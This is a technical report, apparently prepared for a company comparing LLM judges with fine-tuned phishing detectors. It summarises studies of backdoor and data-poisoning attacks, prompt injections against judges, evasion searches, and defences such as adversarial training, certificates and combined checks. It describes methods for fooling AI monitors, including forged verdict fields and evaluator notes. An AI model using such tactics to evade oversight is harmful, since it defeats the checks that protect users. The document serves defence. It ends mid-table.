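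The company could also download a backdoor with its encoder. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered a public model so that the backdoor would survive when someone else fine-tuned it on clean data. They replaced the starting vectors of the trigger words with vectors typical of the label they wanted, then trained the model to respond to the triggers while penalising changes that ordinary fine-tuning tends to undo. With five company names as triggers, the fine-tuned model changed its label every time and was 92% accurate on clean text. The attack was easier because the attackers knew what data the victim would use for fine-tuning.

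An attacker who can't replace the published weights could try to poison the web pages that a developer uses for pretraining. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish after a trigger, but they measured this directly after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that after the later stages of training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when poisoned text made up 0.01% or less of the pretraining data. The swap doesn't create this risk, because the LLM judge's base model was also trained on web text, but it does add the company's own training set to the attack surface.

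### Checking the data and the detector

An ordinary test on a random share of the emails can look excellent in all these cases, so the company needs other measurements.

| Problem | Ordinary test | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | High accuracy | More misses or false alarms on a source left out of training |
| Mistakes copied from a judge | High agreement with the judge | Misses on emails that people labelled, often the same ones the judge misses |
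| Backdoor | Almost unchanged accuracy | Labels that differ from those of similar emails |
| Ageing | High accuracy on old emails | A miss rate that rises from month to month |

For the first check, the company should leave out each source in turn and keep the threshold fixed, because the threshold may not suit new mail. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Collecting phishing and legitimate emails from the same mailboxes and months also helps, so that the source doesn't reveal the label. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of text.

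These checks require records of where each email came from, when it arrived, and which person or model labelled it. If the company later learns that an instruction attack worked on its judge, it can find the affected labels and have people redo them. The company should also limit how many training emails can come from one sender, since the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who inside a company can access the training data.

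Reading a random sample of the data is a weak defence. If 32 of 33,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and may not recognise it. Software can pick out suspicious examples for review, but the concealed poisoned examples that Wallace and colleagues made were still hard to find. With the examples ranked by perplexity, a reader who checked 622 of the 6,970 found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Ranking by similarity to misclassified texts exposed 42 after 1,555 checks, but this method works only once the company knows the trigger.

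Wrong labels are easier to find if the audit doesn't rely on the model that learned from them. Dey and Islam compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The AUROC for finding changed labels was 0.967 when the vectors came from a public encoder that had never seen the labels, but only 0.546, barely better than chance, when they came from the poisoned model. The company could check its email labels the same way, using an encoder it hasn't fine-tuned, although this experiment doesn't show how well that works on text.

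A model can also remain unsafe after an audit with a good detection score. Dey and Islam deleted suspicious examples and retrained the classifier, but about a quarter of the attack's success remained on three of four pairs of image classes. The company can't directly measure how much of an attack remains because it doesn't know the fraudster's trigger. But it can plant its own trigger in a copy of the training data, run the audit, retrain, and test whether the trigger still works.

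To counter the detector's ageing, people should label some new emails every month, including some that it delivered. If they label only the emails it held, the phishing it misses never reaches the training set. The company should test the old detector on these emails before retraining, because it can't use them afterwards to measure how much the detector had aged.

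## Comparing the judge and the detector under the same attacks

Most attack studies test either LLM judges or fine-tuned detectors, and each study uses its own texts and limits on the attacker. The company therefore can't decide on the swap by comparing success rates from different studies. It needs tests that give both designs the same attacked texts, and few exist.

### What the test has to hold fixed

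The attacker's text has to be the same for every system, even though the systems take input in different forms. Li and colleagues generated one text per case. They gave Jev only that text and gave the LLM judges the same text between markers, below a prompt that stated the questions.

The judge and the detector should also apply the same policy. For content moderation, the questions came from a list that TypeSafe recommends and were restated in the LLM judges' prompt. The nearest equivalent for a fixed-label detector is to train it on emails that people labelled under the same policy.

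Thresholds are harder to match. Li and colleagues mostly applied the same numbers to every system, such as 0.5 for phishing. But a score of 0.7 computed by Jev may not mean the same thing as a 0.7 that an LLM judge writes into its answer, so equal thresholds can leave one system much stricter than another. A stricter system is harder to attack but raises more false alarms. The company could instead set each threshold so that every system flags the same share of harmless mail, and then compare the attacks. That requires many more harmless texts than researchers usually collect, because a false-alarm rate of 1% on 100 emails depends on a single email.

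The query budget can change the result more than any other factor. Lan and colleagues ran eight search methods against Jev on the same four sets of texts, and the methods averaged between 11 and 5,756 queries per text. On the set of text-message spam, DeepWordBug, which edits characters and averaged 115 queries, flipped 14.4% of Jev's correct decisions. Charmer, which also edits characters but averaged 5,756 queries, flipped 83.5%. When the researchers counted only edits that left the correct label unchanged, the rates were 3.1% and 50.5%. Some of this difference comes from the methods rather than the number of queries, but a company that tested only DeepWordBug would conclude that Jev was safe from altered characters.

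### Eight systems and four tasks

Li and colleagues tested Jev, Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard 2 (two sizes, counted as one system) and five LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open model GLM. They wrote fifty attack variants in thirteen families and made 64,478 calls. Most conditions used 100 cases, and every system that could do a task received the same cases.

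The comparison covered four tasks: deciding whether a request to a chatbot is harmful (moderation), deciding whether the result of a tool call contains a hidden instruction (injection detection), choosing an AI agent's next action (routing), and labeling an email (phishing detection). The first three have a fairly explicit rule, but phishing detection has none because the sender, the links and the tone all count and none is decisive alone.

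The table shows what the systems flagged without any attack. A dash means the researchers did not run that system on the task or did not report the figure.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Injections flagged | Phishing flagged | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 79% | 27% | 97% | 62% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 64% | 4.6 s |
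| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 61% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 98% | 79% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 98% | 77% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 98% | 81% | 23.9 s |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 30% | 52% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 16% | – | 64% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8% | – | 11% | – | – |

The two purpose-built products, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, did worst at detecting injections. Llama Guard 3's poor result is understandable because its categories describe harmful content, not instructions hidden in a tool's output. But Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect injections, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

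### On moderation, the typed model did best

Plain injections, whether orders aimed at the judge or excuses for the request, got at most 6% of blocked requests through any system. The attack closest to "ignore your question" got none through.

The strongest framing got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 to 28% past the GLM judges and 9% past Jev. The confidence intervals for Jev (3 to 15%) and GPT-6 Astra (44 to 67%) are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

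The framing has two parts, a harmless purpose and a request for only a general explanation, and Li and colleagues tested each part separately.

| Added to the harmful request | Jev | GPT judges | GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose only | 0% | 5–6% | 0–1% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 56–57% | 32–55% |
| Both | 9% | 54–56% | 15–26% |

The attack's effect on the LLM judges comes entirely from the request for an explanation, and naming a purpose even weakens the attack on the GLM judges. The attack works on Jev only when it includes both parts. So Jev differs from the judges in what it is vulnerable to, not only in how resistant it is, and an attack tuned on one design can be badly suited to the other.

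Li and colleagues doubt that all these passes are errors, because the LLM judges seem to rate the fairly harmless answer that the message asks for, whereas Jev seems to rate the harmful request quoted inside it. The damage from a pass depends on what the chatbot then writes, which the study didn't measure. The fraudster can't use an equivalent attack, because the email has to ask for the password or the money to work.

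Jev's lead also depends on the blocking threshold. The request for an explanation lowered its average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, and the policy blocks at 2.0. Li and colleagues point out that a slightly stronger sentence or a slightly different threshold could remove the resistance. Jev also flagged more harmless requests than any LLM judge. A company that loosened the policy to reduce those false alarms would probably lose some of the resistance, but nobody has measured how much.

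On this task, forged records of earlier checks got no requests past Jev and up to 9% past GPT-6 Astra. The paper gives Jev's confidence interval for such results as 0 to 0%, which is too narrow. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling their data, and resampling a set of failed attacks always gives a success rate of 0%. If the true success rate were nearly 4%, attacks on 79 blocked requests would still all fail about one time in twenty.

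Two other tests showed no clear difference between the designs. Across four ways of encoding the request, Jev did worst on base64, which turns text into letters and digits, letting 10% through, but it was the only system that let nothing through when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced Latin letters. Padding the request with up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text got at most 5% past any system. The padding result is weak because the test was meant to include requests close to the threshold, where padding should matter most, but the group chosen as close was actually farther from the threshold than the other group.

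On routing, no system chose the attacker's action in more than 1% of cases. But the injected text raised Jev's average probability for that action by 6.4 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 points for any LLM judge. Jev may be more susceptible to the injected text, or its probabilities may move more when they are near zero. Wu and Lim's adaptive attack raised Jev's probabilities much more often than it changed Jev's choice, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

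### On phishing, the ranking changed

Li and colleagues adapted eighteen of the variants for the email task. The forged records that had failed on moderation worked here. A payload that combined two of them got 29% of flagged emails past Jev, 33% past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 11% past the GLM judges. The difference between Jev and the GPT judges is well within the margin of error. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with Jev would therefore make little difference against this attack, while replacing a GLM judge with Jev would let more flagged emails through.

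Forged fields that gave a verdict on the email, such as the result of a spam check, got between 10 and 24% of the flagged emails past Jev, while fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3 to 5% through. This fits the explanation that injections fail when the rest of the input contradicts them, since little in a well-made phishing email contradicts a record marking it as legitimate.

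These rates may overstate the risk to our company. The test placed the forged fields beside the email's text in a structured input, as if the attacker could write to the whole record, but our fraudster writes only the email. If the company's software puts the entire email into a single field, a forged verdict stays part of the text. The risk is greater if the software also passes on header lines, because some mail servers record spam checks there and a sender can forge such a line.

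Adding one sentence about the text's purpose had the largest effect in the study. It got 62% of flagged phishing emails past Llama Guard 3, between 0 and 28% past the LLM judges and none past Jev. Llama Guard 3 had never changed its verdict on a repeated email, so random variation can't explain the result. But on injection detection, a version of the same sentence made Prompt Guard 2 flag every injection. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to find injections has learned to treat any remark about the input as a sign of an attack. If so, it would presumably also flag harmless texts with such remarks.

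The 62% is weak evidence against detectors, and the 100% is weak evidence for them. Llama Guard 3 writes its label as text, so we can infer little about encoders from its failure. Prompt Guard 2 is the only known fixed-label encoder in the study, and the researchers attacked it on one task and did not run it on phishing. They also had to move its threshold, using the same clean texts on which they then measured its false alarms. The most careful comparison available therefore does not include the system the engineer proposes, an encoder fine-tuned on the company's own phishing.

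Two other studies each provide half of the missing evidence. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three LLM judges on 189 phishing emails rewritten to evade detection. The rewriting got 4.2% of them past GPT-4o, 12.7% past Claude Sonnet 4 and none past Grok-3. Before the rewriting, these older models had caught at least 99.5% of the emails, compared with 61 to 81% for the newer judges in Li and colleagues' test. The emails were therefore probably easy to detect, which would also make them hard to disguise.

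*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) tested two detectors but no LLM judge. It trained both detectors on the same data and tested them on the same manipulated phishing emails. One was DistilBERT, a small encoder, and the other was a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs.

### How much phishing gets through in total

Each total miss rate in the table combines the share of phishing that the system flagged with the highest success rate that Li and colleagues report for a fixed attack on it. Llama Guard 3 flagged 52% of phishing and the attack had a 62% success rate, so its total miss rate is 1 − 0.52 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.80. The GLM row uses the combined forgery. All figures are per 100 phishing emails.

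| System | Missed without attack | Added by the attack | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 21 | 57 |
| Jev | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| GLM judges | 19–23 | 6–9 | 25–31 |

In every row, most of the misses occur even without an attack. Jev misses 38 emails without an attack, and the worst fixed attack adds another 18.

The exact figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for Jev's 29% means it could miss between 49 and 63 emails in total, so Jev and GPT-6 Astra are level. The GLM judges' lead looks safer. The added sentence that fooled Llama Guard 3 reached a 28% success rate against at least one LLM judge. Even if that judge were the weakest GLM judge, it would miss about 45 emails in 100.

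The table also assumes that every phishing email carries the attack. If only one in ten does, Jev misses about 40 in 100 phishing emails and the GLM judges miss about 20 to 24, which is close to their miss rates with no attack. In that case the company should choose mainly by how well each system detects ordinary phishing.

A model with a low attack success rate can still make poor decisions. Lan and colleagues sent 141 altered texts to 30 typed decision models. GLiNER2.5-Decide had the lowest attack success rate, 11.4%, but it answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly before the alterations and 46.8% afterwards. OpenAI Decisions lost a larger share of its correct answers but still got 77.9% right under attack.

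### Whether one model can stand for a design

In Li and colleagues' study, Jev represents all typed decision models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested how representative a single model is. It gave 14 typed decision models and several LLM judges the same questions, each asking which of two answers was better. In 300 of the pairs, the worse answer ended with a note to the evaluator claiming that someone had already verified that answer. The instructions told every system to ignore claims about grading.

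| Systems | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|
| Five typed decision models | 0–4.7% |
| The other nine, including Jev 1.14 (23.3%) | 16.7–49.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small LLM judge | 77.3% |

The typed models differ from each other far more than the best of them differ from the strong LLM judges. Nobody could predict whether a product would resist this note just from knowing that it is a typed decision model or an LLM judge, since LLM judges alone range from 0.4% to 77.3%. A company that replaces a strong judge with a typical typed model would probably become easier to attack this way, while one that replaces a small, cheap judge would probably become harder to attack.

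Comparing Qwen3.5-4B with Kev-4B, a typed decision model trained from the same base model, comes close to isolating the effect of the design. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's verdicts, less than half the rate for Qwen3.5-4B, which writes its answers as text. The difference in output may explain the lower rate, but Kev-4B was also trained differently. Larger versions of Kev lost more of their correct verdicts: 23% at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion.

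The note often backfired with the stronger LLM judges. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answer contained the note, presumably because it looked suspicious. Prompt Guard 2, a fixed-label encoder, reacted the same way to the sentence about purpose, so this reaction is not limited to large language models.

Subramanian also tested edits that contained no instruction, using an existing set of rewritten answers. When the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone, the LLM judges kept only 9 to 42% of their verdicts. The four typed models in this test, apart from Kev-4B, kept 11 to 60%. Two language models had checked that these rewrites preserved the content of the answer. Invented citations changed about 30% of the LLM judges' verdicts and 18 to 28% of the typed models'. So the two designs were about equally weak against edits like these, which switching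 to a classifier wouldn't block. However, all these systems read a question with the text, and choosing between two answers is a different task from filtering mail.

### Encoders against judges on harmful answers

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared how well LLM judges and fine-tuned encoders with fixed labels decide whether a chatbot has given a harmful answer. They sent 9,968 prompts, each in several versions, to 16 language models and collected 563,216 pairs of prompt and answer. Seven judges (five prompted language models and two versions of Llama Guard) then voted on every pair.

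The judges agreed little more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.23. The researchers therefore also made a cleaner training set from the pairs that either no judge or at least five judges had called harmful. It contained 307,000 pairs, with a kappa of about 0.81. They fine-tuned two sizes of Ettin, an encoder from the ModernBERT family, with about 150 and 400 million parameters.

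The test used 42,899 new pairs from four newer chatbots and two benchmarks not used in training. The false alarm figures in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and share of pairs flagged.

| System | Harmful pairs missed | False alarms per 10,000 harmless pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 20.8% | 140 | 0.767 |
| SORRY-Bench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.2% | 320 | 0.706 |
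| Ettin-150M | 42.2% | 240 | 0.547 |
| Ettin-400M | 14.6% | 980 | 0.449 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 210 | 0.385 |
| Claude Judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.6% | 2,140 | 0.319 |

Of the two encoders, Ettin-150M has a higher F1 score than Ettin-400M but misses almost three times as many harmful answers, so a company that chose by F1 alone would overlook the difference. The AILuminate judge misses fewer harmful answers and raises fewer false alarms than Ettin-150M, and the SORRY-Bench judge does the same against Ettin-400M. But both encoders beat Llama Guard 4 on F1, and the prompted judges differ so much that the choice of judge matters as much as the choice between a judge and an encoder.

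Jeon and colleagues attribute much of the encoders' error to noisy labels, because F1 rose to about 0.80 and 0.89 on test pairs where the judges agreed. But those pairs are also the easiest, and they were picked by the same judges whose votes trained the encoders, so the rise is weaker evidence of label noise than it seems.

A bigger problem is that the test labels come from the benchmarks and describe the prompt, not the answer. When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the pair can still be labelled "harmful", and a system that correctly passes the refusal is scored as missing a harmful pair. The published rates are also hard to reconcile with this description of the labels. They imply that just under 5% of the test pairs were labelled harmful, but the 100 harmful behaviours from one of the benchmarks, JailbreakBench, already make up 7% of the 1,400 source items. The ranking of the systems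 is probably more reliable than any single figure, since all of them were scored against the same labels.

Some of the test prompts split a harmful request over several innocent turns and asked the chatbot to combine its answers at the end. Ettin-150M missed 50.6% of the resulting harmful pairs, and Ettin-400M missed 11.6%, its lowest miss rate for any kind of attack. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless call such attacks a fundamental limitation of encoders, because both models saw only the last question and answer.

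The limitation seems to come from what the software sends to the model. A fraudster may exchange a few friendly emails with an employee before asking for a payment, and both an encoder and an LLM judge lack that context if they read only the last email. ModernBERT and related models accept long texts, so the company could give the detector the whole thread.

All the attacks in this study aimed to make a chatbot produce something harmful, not to mislead the judge or the encoder that read the result. The table therefore compares the two designs on difficult material, but doesn't show which an attacker could fool more easily.

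### False alarms, speed and the price of an attack

In Li and colleagues' moderation test, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests and the LLM judges flagged 9 to 17%. At those rates, a person who spent a minute on each flag would need 45 hours to review Jev's flags from 10,000 harmless requests, and 15 to 28 hours to review a judge's. The real numbers should be lower, because the researchers chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The test also included only 100 harmless requests, so Jev's rate could be anywhere from 19% to 36%.

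On phishing, Jev and the LLM judges flagged at most one of 100 legitimate emails, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 10, or 1,000 per 10,000. Even zero in 100 is weak evidence that a mail filter has a low false-positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of legitimate emails would still flag none in a sample of 100 about one time in twenty, and it would create 300 reviews per 10,000 emails. The company needs to test several thousand of its own legitimate emails to distinguish a filter that holds a handful per 10,000 from one that holds hundreds.

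An attacker can also cause false alarms. When Li and colleagues added a slightly alarming reassurance to harmless requests, the share that the GLM judges flagged rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The shares flagged by Jev and the GPT judges changed no more than they did when the same requests were repeated. This favours Jev, but Jev already flagged 27% of the harmless requests before the reassurance was added.

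The usual argument for the swap is speed and price. On the same server, Jeon and colleagues measured median times of 3.6 to 20 milliseconds for the encoders and 718 to 917 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4. The server cost $22.03 an hour, which at full load works out to about $0.025 per 1,000 texts for Ettin-150M and about $4.70 for Llama Guard 4. The encoders can also run on a machine without a graphics processor for $0.25 an hour, but more slowly.

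An LLM judge need not be expensive, however. Subramanian calculated a cost of $0.07 to $0.29 per 1,000 judgements for Claude Haiku 5.5, two to four times that of a small typed model at Jev's price. For a company with 10,000 emails a day, the higher figure comes to less than $3 a day, far below the cost of 45 hours of reviewing. At that volume, differences in missed phishing and false alarms should matter more than the computing cost.

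Speed also helps the attacker. Li and colleagues ran an adaptive search on the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold. It drew on nine phrases, kept each one that moved the verdict towards a pass and stopped after eight queries. The search succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. On phishing, it succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50 emails against Jev and 13 to 20 against GPT-6 Astra. Most of the phrases came from attacks on LLM judges, which favours Jev. FlipJev's much longer search for suffixes suited to Jev did considerably better.

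Hiding the probabilities protected neither system. When the search could see only the decision, it succeeded on 4 moderation requests against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. Successful searches against Jev needed a median of six queries, compared with four when the probabilities were visible.

The whole moderation search took about 200 seconds against Jev and cost $0.05, or one cent per success. Against GPT-6 Astra it took about 1,600 seconds, and the paper doesn't report the cost. Jev let through one request every 40 seconds and GPT-6 Astra one every 145 seconds. Jev looks at least as robust as the judge per attempt, but it lets through more than three times as many requests per hour of an attacker's time. The small counts make that ratio very uncertain.

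The difference in speed matters more for long searches. At the median times above, an attacker who sent Charmer's 5,756 queries for one text in sequence would need a little over an hour against Jev and more than seven hours against GPT-6 Astra. Against an encoder as fast as Ettin-150M, the same queries would take about 90 seconds.

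## Hardening the detector and combining it with a judge

The company can run the same searches on its own detector before a fraudster does, and then train it on the emails that got through. It can also use methods that prove certain edits won't change the verdict, or keep the LLM judge as a second check.

### Training on successful attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to fool it. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give the standard formula, which for our detector becomes

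minimise over θ: the average over training emails x of [ the largest loss(x′, y; θ) for any x′ in S(x) ]

θ stands for the detector's weights, y is the email's correct label, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the trainer allows. An attack searches for the version with the largest loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Zhang and colleagues work with images, where S(x) contains every image within a small distance of the original. For emails, the company has to choose a set of edits, such as one typo per word or ten extra tokens at the end, and the formula gives no guarantee about edits outside that set.

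Even within the set, training can't find the true maximum. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed only swaps between similar words and still counted a median of 10³¹ versions per film review. The trainer therefore uses the worst version that a search finds in the available time. Jia and colleagues note that Ebrahimi and colleagues could run only a quick search during training, and that a slower search still found versions that fooled the resulting models.

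Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested adversarial training on flagging spam email, a task close to ours, and on several other tasks. They replaced the output layer of the text-generating models Pythia and Qwen2.5 with a classification layer, which makes the models fixed-label detectors but not encoders. Their main attack, GCG, uses the model's weights to find ten tokens that change the verdict when appended to a text. In each training round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

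After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends tokens, but less well to attacks that put the tokens elsewhere. When the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. With the tokens at the start, no model was reliably protected. A fraudster facing a detector trained only on suffixes could therefore move the same kind of string to the top of the email.

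Training on several kinds of edit should help harden the detector. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared training on simple character and word edits, token swaps chosen with gradients, small changes to the token vectors, and inserted sentences. Protection against one kind of attack often didn't extend to others, and resistance to word swaps did little against inserted text. Combining methods could protect better than using one alone, even against the attack that one was designed for. Training the models to score paraphrases alike gave only limited gains, which matters here because a phishing attacker can rewrite the whole email. The models tested rank search results or grade chatbot answers, so the results for a phishing detector may differ.

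After the easy step of cleaning characters, the company could train the detector on typos, substituted words and text added in varying positions. It should leave at least one kind of attack out of training and test the detector on it with a large query budget. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates each, and warn that smaller budgets can make a model look more robust than it is.

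### Whether a larger detector is safer

Howe and colleagues found that making a model bigger without hardening it doesn't reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, their attack succeeded almost every time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often when the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews but not on spam.

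Model size matters more once adversarial training begins. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total because they use more on each example.

The attacker can also use more computation, and success rates rose smoothly as they did, without leveling off. For every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate. If the computation the attacker needed rose with the square root of the defender's, for example, the company would have to use four times as much to make the fraudster use twice as much. Larger models were harder to attack at a given level of training, so Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

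The company trains the detector once, while an attacker using this method has to search again for every email. This comparison leaves out that advantage, which a universal trigger would remove.

### Proving that no listed substitution works

A certificate is a proof that no edit in a defined set changes the verdict on a particular text. Jones and colleagues' robust encodings provide such proofs for typos, and two other methods provide them for word substitutions.

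The first is interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues applied to text. For each word in the email, a program collects the vectors of all permitted substitutes and records the lowest value l and the highest value u of every component. It then works out how low and how high each number in the next layer could go, and repeats this up to the final score. For a layer that computes w·z + b, the bounds are

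w·(l + u)/2 + b ± |w|·(u − l)/2

where |w| contains the absolute values of the weights. If even the lowest possible phishing score is above the threshold, no permitted combination of substitutes can get the email delivered. One pass covers all 10³¹ versions, but the intervals also include vectors that belong to no word, so the method can fail to certify an email that is in fact safe.

For an ordinary network, the intervals are too wide to prove almost anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep them narrow, by minimising

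(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss

where κ sets how much weight the proof gets. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual. Checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas a search for successful attacks on the same reviews took over three hours.

This method's intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to use on BERT, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022).

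*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this by using only the classifier's outputs. Its method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the email, randomly replaces words in each copy with related words, and has the classifier label every copy. The majority label is the verdict. Hauser and colleagues' random replacement works similarly but comes without a proof.

The proof depends on how similar the random copies of two emails are. Suppose "suspended" and "blocked" each have 100 possible random replacements and share 95 of them. Swapping one word for the other then leaves most of the random copies unchanged, and the overlap is 0.95. If the attacker may change every word, the share of copies labelled "phishing" can move by at most

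q = 1 − (the product, over all words, of the lowest overlap with any permitted synonym)

With g as the share of copies of the original email labelled "phishing", the verdict is certain to hold if

g − (1 − g) − 2q > 0

In an invented email, three words have lowest overlaps of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98, and all other words have an overlap of 1. Then q = 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.106. If the classifier labels 70% of the copies "phishing", the left side is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.212 = 0.188, so no combination of listed synonyms can get the email delivered. If it labels only 60% "phishing", the left side is −0.012 and there is no certificate, though there may still be no successful attack. In practice the program estimates g from a sample of copies, so it also has to allow for sampling error.

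Many words with imperfect overlaps make q large. Thirty words, each with an overlap of 0.98, give a q of 0.45, and certification would then require the classifier to label more than 95% of the copies "phishing". SAFER can still certify long reviews because words in small groups of synonyms all share the same replacements, which gives them an overlap of 1.

The table shows the results on film reviews. The certified column counts reviews that the model classifies correctly under every permitted substitution.

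| Model and training | Accuracy, unaltered text | Accuracy under a search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary (Jia and colleagues) | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Same, with randomly substituted training texts | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Same, trained with interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Convolutional network, SAFER (Ye and colleagues) | 88.1% | – | 81.2% |
| BERT, ordinary | 91% | 20.1% | – |
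| BERT, SAFER | at least 87.4% | – | 87.4% |

The two groups of rows use different synonym lists. When Ye and colleagues reran the interval method under their own rules, it certified 79.7% of the reviews, slightly less than SAFER's 81.2% on the same type of network. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified 24.9% and the interval method 14.0%. The 2022 paper's method certified 76.5% of film reviews and beat its competitors by about seven points, but this is below SAFER's original result for BERT. Certified percentages from different papers therefore can't be ranked unless the permitted edits are the same.

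SAFER can also trade ordinary accuracy for provable robustness by changing how many random replacements it allows per word. With up to 20 replacements, it certified 65.6% of reviews, and with up to 100, it certified 81.2% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With 1,000, ordinary accuracy fell to 67.5% because words in the same group no longer meant the same thing. In the 2022 paper's comparison, SAFER gained some robustness, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

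### Edits that no certificate covers

A synonym certificate doesn't cover words missing from its synonym list, an added sentence or a new version of the whole email. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to a limited number of inserted, deleted and replaced words. It deletes words at random from each copy instead of replacing them, and deletes a larger share from longer texts. On four sets of texts, one of them spam email, this raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points.

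A certificate that covers a few inserted words doesn't cover an added paragraph or free rewriting. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for preserving meaning. A certificate also applies only to small changes to an email that the detector already flags, so a fraudster can start with an email that the detector misses.

Smoothing is also expensive to run, because the proof applies only to the majority verdict over many copies of a text. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each verdict and 4,000 more for each certificate. At the $0.025 per 1,000 texts calculated earlier for a small encoder, verdicts on 10,000 emails a day would cost about $250. The true cost may be lower because copies with deleted words are shorter, but a cheap LLM judge would cost less than $3 for the same emails.

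*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a different kind of guarantee for judges, a statistical limit on the share of attacks that a judge misses, calculated from labelled examples. The limit holds for new texts drawn from the same mix as those examples. A change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it, and it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker.

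### Two ways to combine a detector and a judge

The company could use both systems. It could hold an email when either the detector or the judge flags it, which we call either-flags. Or it could send the judge only the emails the detector flags and hold those the judge also flags, which we call confirm-flags.

Suppose the detector misses 20% of phishing messages and the judge misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, so the either-flags rule lets through 6%. The confirm-flags rule lets through any phishing message that at least one of them misses, which is 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 44%.

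Holding an email when either the detector or the judge flags it misses fewer attacks than requiring both to flag it, but causes more false alarms. If the detector flags 200 of 10,000 harmless emails, the judge flags 100, and their false alarms are independent, the first rule holds about 298 harmless emails and the second holds about 2.

Independence is too optimistic, because a well-written email with an ordinary-looking link is hard for both systems. With a correlation r between the two systems' errors, the share that both miss is

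m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. At a correlation of about 0.5, both systems miss 15% instead of 6%.

Suppose an attacker evades the detector by substituting words in 40% of the emails it would have flagged. The detector then misses 520 of 1,000 emails. If the same substitutions also work on 25% of the emails the judge would have flagged, the judge misses 475. The numbers in the table are invented. The shared errors correspond to a correlation of about 0.5.

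| Per 1,000 phishing emails | Detector misses | Judge misses | Either-flags delivers | Confirm-flags delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
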